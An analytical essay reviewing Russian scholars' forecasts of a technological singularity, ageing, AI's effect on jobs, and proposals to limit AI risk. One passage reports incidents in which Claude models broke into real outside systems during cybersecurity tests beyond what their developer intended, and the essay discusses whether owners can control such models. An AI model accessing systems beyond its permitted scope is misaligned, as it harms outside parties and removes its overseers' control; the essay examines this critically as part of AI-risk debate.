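A hyperbola fits so well because of how the phases shorten. If each phase is shorter than the last by the same proportion, the lengths add up to a finite total, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one, and the growth rates fall exactly on a hyperbola. A constant of 3.32 corresponds to phases that shrink by 30 per cent each time. The authors' phases, from the first of 10,000 years to the last forecast one of 10 years, shrink by an average of 27 per cent. The singularity therefore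 follows from how they divided up history, not from a separate record of inventions or productivity. Historians also know more about recent centuries and tend to divide them more finely, which would make the phases shorten even if technology had advanced more steadily.

The R² is equally high for both dates, which are 88 years apart, so it gives no reason to prefer either one. Including the four forecast phases moved the date from 2018 to 2106. The authors derived those phases from their phase ratios, so 2106 restates their forecast and does not confirm it. On the first curve, the phase that began in 1995 lasts about 11 years, but the authors expect it to last 35.

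### A singularity that means slowing down

The authors treat the singular date of 2106 as the point before which the curve has to bend towards slower growth, not as a moment when anything becomes infinite. The summary of the 2020 paper describes it as an "inflection zone" where growth will not be exceptionally high. Korotayev puts the uncertainty at 20 to 30 years either way.

Their precedent for this is world population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar hyperbola to population figures and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade or so. Grinin and colleagues think technological growth will slow too, because the two are linked. They cite the economist Michael Kremer's argument that a larger population contains more people who can come up with new ideas, and they find a correlation of 0.93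 between world population and their own figures for the rate of technological growth. If population stops growing late this century, technology should lose one of its main sources of acceleration.

Grinin and his co-authors expect the effect of ageing on innovation to reverse at about the same time. Until the 2070s or 2080s, ageing drives innovation by raising demand for medicine. After that, a much older population would hold innovation back, because older people tend to want fewer new goods, find new skills harder to learn, and are no longer trying to build a career. The forecast of slower growth is therefore consistent with a breakthrough between the 2030s and the 2070s, which would come during the last long period of acceleration before the slowdown. They see the sluggish decades since the 1970s as a pause before this breakthrough.

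Their example of an ageing society is Japan, with its weak growth and cautious consumers. The example supports the claim about consumption better than the claim about technology, since they say that Japan has kept developing scientifically without much GDP growth. The link between population and technology may also be weakening, because Kremer's argument is about human inventors, and AI systems that do research add to the supply of ideas without a rise in the birth rate. If AI's share of research keeps growing, the end of population growth will be a much weaker reason to expect a slowdown.

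### Kurzweil and a rival date

This reading of the singularity explains much of the hostility to Kurzweil's optimism in the 2016 book. Grinin and colleagues object especially, in their article on the sixth wave, to the idea that exponential growth in technological power will soon make people immortal. They attribute the idea's popularity partly to the lack of a general theory of technological change. Korotayev, in a separate analysis, finds no reason to expect the enormous acceleration that Kurzweil predicts near the date of the singularity.

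The two sides disagree less about the calculated date of the singularity than about what will happen then. Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to a list of milestones from Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis, running from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet, and got a date of 2029. A similar list by the Russian scholar Alexander Panov gave 2027.

Korotayev has since co-written a much more dramatic forecast. In *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности* ("The world is on the threshold of the era of technological singularity"), Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability that human-level AI will arrive by 2027–2029 "close to one", on the grounds that these years coincide with the dates of the evolutionary singularity. They expect the mechanism of human evolution to change fundamentally, and the direction of evolution to remain open for 15 to 20 years afterwards.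 They hope that a partnership of humans and AI will keep it on a progressive path.

Anton Grinin did not write this article, which differs sharply from his 2020 paper with Korotayev. The same turning point cannot fall in both 2027–2029 and 2106, though it might bring both human-level AI and, later, slower growth. The argument from coincidence is also weak. A curve through milestones such as the origin of life contains no information about how well AI systems work, so a matching date cannot make human-level AI nearly certain. Evidence about the systems themselves might justify a high estimate.

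In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of singularity in economics* (2025), the economist Rostislav Kapeliushnikov doubts that explosive growth is close, partly because of Baumol's cost disease: the sectors where productivity rises fastest make up a shrinking share of GDP, so the slow sectors increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows. He adds that if a singularity were near, some key economic indicators would already look unusual. This is a good reply to forecasts of explosive growth, but a much weaker one to forecasts of human-level AI, which could exist for some time before it changed the economic statistics. Baumol's argument is also a problem for the medicine-first claim, because health care is a classic example of a slow sector.

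### Two reviews of the 2024 book

*Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging* brings these forecasts together. By Harper's account, it forecasts that world population will level off at nine to ten billion late this century and that average life expectancy could pass ninety. It also predicts conflict between generations and lower consumption, and warns that older voters could come to dominate politics.

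Harper accepts most of this, calling the fit of the growth curve astounding and agreeing that the singularity is an artefact of the mathematics. Harper's reservations are mostly about how smoothly the change will go. Harper notes that complex systems produce events nobody can predict, and argues that a cybernetic society would need deliberate variety in its design, because a society that only selects what already works will reach a dead end.

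Komlosy is also impressed, and writes that there is hardly a more precise or comprehensive forecast of the move from industrial to "cybernetic capitalism". She finds the double role of ageing convincing. But she says the forecast shows "technological solutionism", the belief that technology can fix social problems, and she wants more attention to the limits of supposedly self-improving systems and to public resistance. She also asks whether the long, protected and closely monitored life it describes would threaten individual freedom, even though the authors reject transhumanist fantasies.

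This last question is the most important one in either review, because the medical forecast depends on constant monitoring. A biochip that adjusts treatment has to collect data all the time, and someone will control that data. In *Sociopolitical Transformations*, Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Malkov (2023) take the political danger seriously and describe two extreme outcomes: a "new feudalism", which revives totalitarian rule with cybernetic tools, and a cooperative "World-Organism" with direct democracy through networks. They expect an outcome between the two.

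As an example of resistance, Komlosy says the pandemic produced a mass movement against digital surveillance. Her account of the pandemic is unreliable, since she describes COVID-19 as a fairly curable disease with a low risk of death and says governments and the media turned it into a crisis. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Still, she is right that the public can slow or redirect a technology, and a forecast based on phase lengths does not account for that.

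## General AI, the risks of AI and how to limit them

In the afterword to their 2016 book, Grinin and Grinin were already worried about constant monitoring. They warned of a new "Big Brother" who would know people's online activity, family trees, medical histories and perhaps thoughts. They hardly discussed AI itself there, writing mostly about ageing, morals and the family, including a fear that growing children in artificial wombs would break the link between generations. They also hoped that the world would one day regulate the pace of technological progress. They thought this impossible for now, because countries compete mainly through economic growth, but they took safer drugs and cleaner production as evidence that partial control can work.

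AI plays a bigger part in their later work. Grinin and Grinin (2022), in *Будущие технологии XXI столетия* ("Future Technologies of the 21st Century"), call AI and communications technology the key technologies of the present, but think they can produce the next breakthrough only as part of other technologies. They treat a future led by AI as an alternative to their main, medical scenario. They also warn that self-regulating systems built on advanced AI could bring total control over people's behaviour and consumption, and that society must find a way to check this "faceless and anonymous" power. In an English chapter on the same forecast, Grinin and Grinin (2023), in *Technologies*, also expect both benefits and risks from AI.

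By 2024, Anton Grinin, Leonid Grinin and Igor Grinin blamed the people who own AI, whereas they had earlier seen its power as faceless. They do so in the two articles that make up *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, which appear to be Anton Grinin's latest detailed work on AI.

### Far off, but closer than expected

Grinin and colleagues prefer to define general AI as a system that can perform most of the tasks a human can. These include physical tasks, such as taking keys out of a pocket, so a general AI would need a body. They also list required abilities, including foresight and practical wisdom, and remark that people who have them are rare. A footnote in the second article gives a stricter definition, under which the system must be able to perform any task that humans can. The choice of definition could easily change the expected arrival date of general AI by decades.

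They regard general AI as a hypothesis, aren't sure that anyone can build it even in principle, and think it is "still far away". But they also write that ChatGPT and similar systems have brought it much closer than many specialists had thought possible. Both statements can be true, but they are hard to test because neither gives a date. Korotayev made a much bolder forecast, 2027–2029, in *Мир стоит на пороге эпохи технологической сингулярности*.

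Grinin and colleagues attribute the recent progress mainly to enormous spending with government support. Spending did drive much of it, but researchers also found far more efficient ways to train models. The second article adds a mistaken technical reason for doubt, that the most advanced neural networks have dozens of layers while the human brain has hundreds of thousands or millions. The cerebral cortex has about six layers of cells, and people recognize a face so quickly that the signal has time to pass through only perhaps a hundred neurons in a row.

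### Four fears

The second article answers four fears that were common in 2023:

| Fear | Claim they reject | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| AI will subjugate people | AI will become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches | Only the people who control AI can subjugate others |
| AI will take our jobs | 30 to 50 per cent of today's jobs will go by 2030 | AI assists at first; it begins to replace people in writing within 5 to 15 years, drivers within 30, programmers over decades |
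| Change will speed up | The pace will rise at least tenfold | A significant but smaller rise; unimaginably better language models in 10 to 20 years |
| AI will replace teachers | This will happen in about ten years | At least several decades, and probably never completely |

The comparison with cockroaches comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who said in 2023 that the progress of AI terrified him. Grinin and colleagues call this "technological hysteria". They add that people usually find a counterweight to a dangerous technology, as mutual deterrence made nuclear war less likely. But deterrence worked between governments that wanted to survive, and the equivalent for an AI system is not obvious.

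On jobs, Grinin and colleagues point to labour shortages and to satellite navigation, which made taxi drivers' work easier without replacing them. The navigation example is less comforting than they suggest, because it also let newcomers compete with drivers who had spent years learning a city. They themselves expect AI to help non-professionals enter skilled fields, and this can lower pay even if the jobs survive. They think low-skilled workers in creative trades and programming will suffer first, as happened in photography, where many studios closed but good photographers still find work.

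They are especially critical of IBM, which forecast that 40 per cent of the world's workforce, or 1.4 billion people, would need new skills within three years. They think IBM chose such figures to get clients to invest. But they are very interested in IBM's idea that people who use AI will replace people who don't. They ask whether AI will assist the specialist or the specialist will become an appendage of AI, as Marx and Engels said the factory worker became an appendage of the machine. The answer depends a lot on who sets the pace of work and who is responsible for mistakes, which can't be learned by counting lost jobs.

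They already seem to have overestimated how long work will take to change. They expected programming to become much easier and programmers' pay and numbers to fall, but over decades. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. This shows that programming work can change within two or three years, but not that programmers have lost their jobs, since Anthropic is not a typical employer and its engineers now direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

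AI agents have also improved quickly at freelance work. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real paid projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The index doesn't measure the share of jobs AI could replace, since freelancers also have to find clients and work out what they want, and many jobs can't be done from a computer. But Grinin and colleagues wrote that a 30 per cent reduction in occupations by 2030 "cannot be", and that certainty is no longer justified.

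They did better on acceleration. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This is a large increase, but much less than tenfold. It is too early to judge the forecast about teachers.

### Who controls the tool

The reply to Hofstadter rests on an argument that Grinin and colleagues set out at the end of the second article:

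1. Whoever manages a technology controls it, at least in its main intended use.
2. No non-human intelligence is an independent actor, and they believe none ever will be.
3. The elites who control AI escape society's control through secrecy, monopoly, corruption and the power of the state.

They conclude that the danger comes from these elites rather than from the power of AI, and that society should control the technology's "customers" instead of the technology.

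The warning about elites doesn't depend on the claim that AI won't become an independent actor. A few unaccountable people with a very powerful technology are dangerous whether or not it can also act on its own. Grinin and colleagues need the claim only to rule out an additional danger, AI that nobody controls, and they offer little support for it except a comparison with military and biological technologies. The biological comparison weakens their case, because a virus that escapes from a laboratory has no intentions, yet its owners can't regain control of it. So even if AI never becomes an independent actor, people may not always control it.

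The claim also fits badly with the forecast of self-regulating systems. Harper expects these systems to form a level of organization "beyond human control" and finds the prospect intriguing and frightening.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, although the company had not intended them to. So the people who managed the models did not control them, at least for a time.

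The Grinins could defend their position better by arguing that a model can escape control without having aims of its own. In these incidents people had set the task, built the test and left the connection to the internet open, and the models pursued the task recklessly. On this view the models were faulty tools, and the right response is to hold the company responsible, as the Grinins already want. The 2025 *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* lends this some support by treating large models as a way for people to use what others have written and learned, rather than as autonomous agents. Grinin and colleagues similarly trace the success of language models to the human texts, pictures and conversations in the training data.

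This defence justifies the demand for accountable owners, but it doesn't show that owners are the whole problem. Supervision and legal liability give a company a strong reason to learn to predict what its model will do, but even an honest company can still fail to do so.

### "Globalists" and the stock market

Grinin and colleagues say that AI became a major public issue in 2023 largely because the forces behind it wanted to create hype and raise the price of technology shares. They give more evidence for this than for most of their charges. They cite the data company FactSet, which calculated that companies that mentioned AI in their second-quarter earnings reports did better on the stock market than those that didn't. They also note that Tesla's value rose by $80 billion in a day in September 2023, after Morgan Stanley analysts predicted large gains from its planned Dojo supercomputer.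 They compare the mood to the dot-com bubble. Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025, though it later announced a restart.

This shows that investors rewarded talk of AI and that companies had a motive to exaggerate, but not that anyone managed a campaign or that the technology was unimportant. The first article explains the industry's turn to AI more simply: most people who could buy a computer or a phone already had one, so the digital giants needed something new to sell.

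Later spending and revenue figures count against Grinin and colleagues' doubts about AI's finances. In 2024 they seriously doubted that Microsoft and OpenAI would carry out Stargate, a planned $100 billion computing cluster, and thought its announcement was more likely to prolong the rally in shares. *Tom's Hardware* put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion in 2025, and *Fortune* reported plans for 2026 totaling as much as $740 billion. Grinin and colleagues also thought that chatbots were unlikely to become a product that many people would pay for, since companies gave some of the services away. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026.

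The Grinins wrote that the rally had no "fundamental reasons", but revenue on this scale is a fundamental reason. They may still be right that share prices went too high, since heavy spending doesn't disprove a bubble. Railway companies laid a lot of useful track in the 1840s, and many of their investors still lost money.

They also rejected Goldman Sachs's forecast that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7 per cent over ten years, and thought even 1 per cent would be optimistic. It is too early to judge that forecast. Companies can spend a lot on a technology, and earn a lot from it, years before its effect on GDP is clear.

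The political half of the charge is much weaker. Grinin and colleagues say that "globalists", together with governments and large corporations, may use AI to enslave humanity, but they never name the globalists, so readers can't check the claim. They do cite American government funding for brain research, including $100 million for MICrONS, a project to map a cubic millimetre of brain tissue. They complain that secretive bodies are the main users of such work, but the MICrONS scientists published their map openly in 2025.

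### Dangers they think people overlook

Political profiling is the most convincing of the neglected dangers that Grinin and colleagues describe. A campaign can use a language model to analyse what members of a group write, infer how they think and track how the group changes, and so influence them more effectively. Outsiders can't inspect the model, so voters may not know that anyone is doing this. Grinin and colleagues give no example of an election in which it happened, but none of the steps is technically difficult. They are also suspicious of "Democracy by Design", a European research project on digital participation, because its aims include shaping people's views and correcting false information. They are right to ask who would decide what is false, though part of their objection is to left-wing politics.

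They want to stop research on mind-reading. Their main example is a decoder that learns to match a person's brain activity to podcasts they hear during up to 15 hours in a scanner. It can then produce a rough paraphrase of what the person hears or imagines. The researchers at the University of Texas at Austin who built it found that it failed on people it hadn't trained on, and that participants could defeat it by thinking about something else. It is therefore a poor tool for policing people's thoughts at present, though better sensors could change that. Their other example, "Thought Cloning", trained an artificial agent to imitate people's stated reasoning along with their actions, which doesn't involve reading minds.

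Grinin and colleagues say that companies listen to people's conversations for commercial purposes. They describe the practice as flourishing but offer no evidence of how common it is.

Finally, they complain that developers treat the world's texts, pictures and music as if they belonged to no one. They mention the Hollywood writers' strike, a lawsuit by American authors against OpenAI, and Russian voice actors who want protection from synthetic copies of their voices. They misread Japanese law when they expect a possible ban on training with other people's work, since it has allowed such training in most cases since 2019. The issue is also no longer under-reported. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, although the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

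### Strict limits first

The 2016 book already recommended setting limits in advance. For AI, the Grinins want those limits tight at first and looser later, because nobody can calculate the technology's long-term consequences. They also want transparent algorithms, restrictions on the use of copyrighted work, and the break-up of monopolies. They think schools and universities should teach everyone to use AI as thoroughly as reading and arithmetic, so that AI enthusiasts don't push out independent thinkers.

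The Grinins recommend alignment, which they describe as making sure that a language model's behaviour helps people and doesn't harm them. Developers usually do this by strengthening desired behaviour and weakening undesired behaviour, which the Grinins compare to raising children. They accept that such training has fundamental limits, but expect safety rules to make accidents rare and tolerable, as such rules have for other machines. They mention Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a first step and say that serious changes in the law must follow.

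The comparison with parenting fits poorly with the claim that AI is only a tool. Parents raise children because children will one day act without them, and a tool needs no such preparation. If developers have to teach a model how to behave when they aren't watching, they already expect it to do things they haven't specifically chosen.

Limiting capabilities raises a similar problem. If the danger lies only in the owners, it isn't clear why the technology needs a cap. The Grinins could answer that society also restricts explosives, which have no will of their own, because they give their holders too much power. This is a good answer, and it makes most of their programme consistent. But they would then have to give up the slogan that society should control the customers and not the technology, since a cap controls the technology directly. And their own reason for the cap, that the consequences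 are impossible to calculate, would apply even if every owner were trustworthy.

Grinin and colleagues' demand for regulation is harder to reconcile with their distrust of the state. They call UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics useful but say that nobody intends to follow it. They dismiss the White House's 2022 principles as inadequate, partly because government agencies themselves violate them. They would welcome a United Nations body for AI but expect rivalry between the great powers to limit it. The European Union's AI Act is the only measure they really approve of. They consider it an important step and hope other countries will copy it.

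They cite a Chinese proposal to prohibit generative AI if more than 5 per cent of its training data is "illegal and harmful", which includes anything that the state's internet censorship blocks. They ask how to limit AI without strengthening government power, but don't answer the question. One possible answer is to divide the work among a regulator that sets the limits, courts that hear complaints against it, and outside researchers who can inspect both the companies' models and the government's. The same rules would have to bind the police and intelligence services, for which governments most often make exceptions.

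Breaking up monopolies would also make strict limits harder to enforce, because a regulator can watch five large developers more easily than fifty small ones. Strict limits in turn favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and safety tests. The Grinins ask for both measures and don't say which should take priority.
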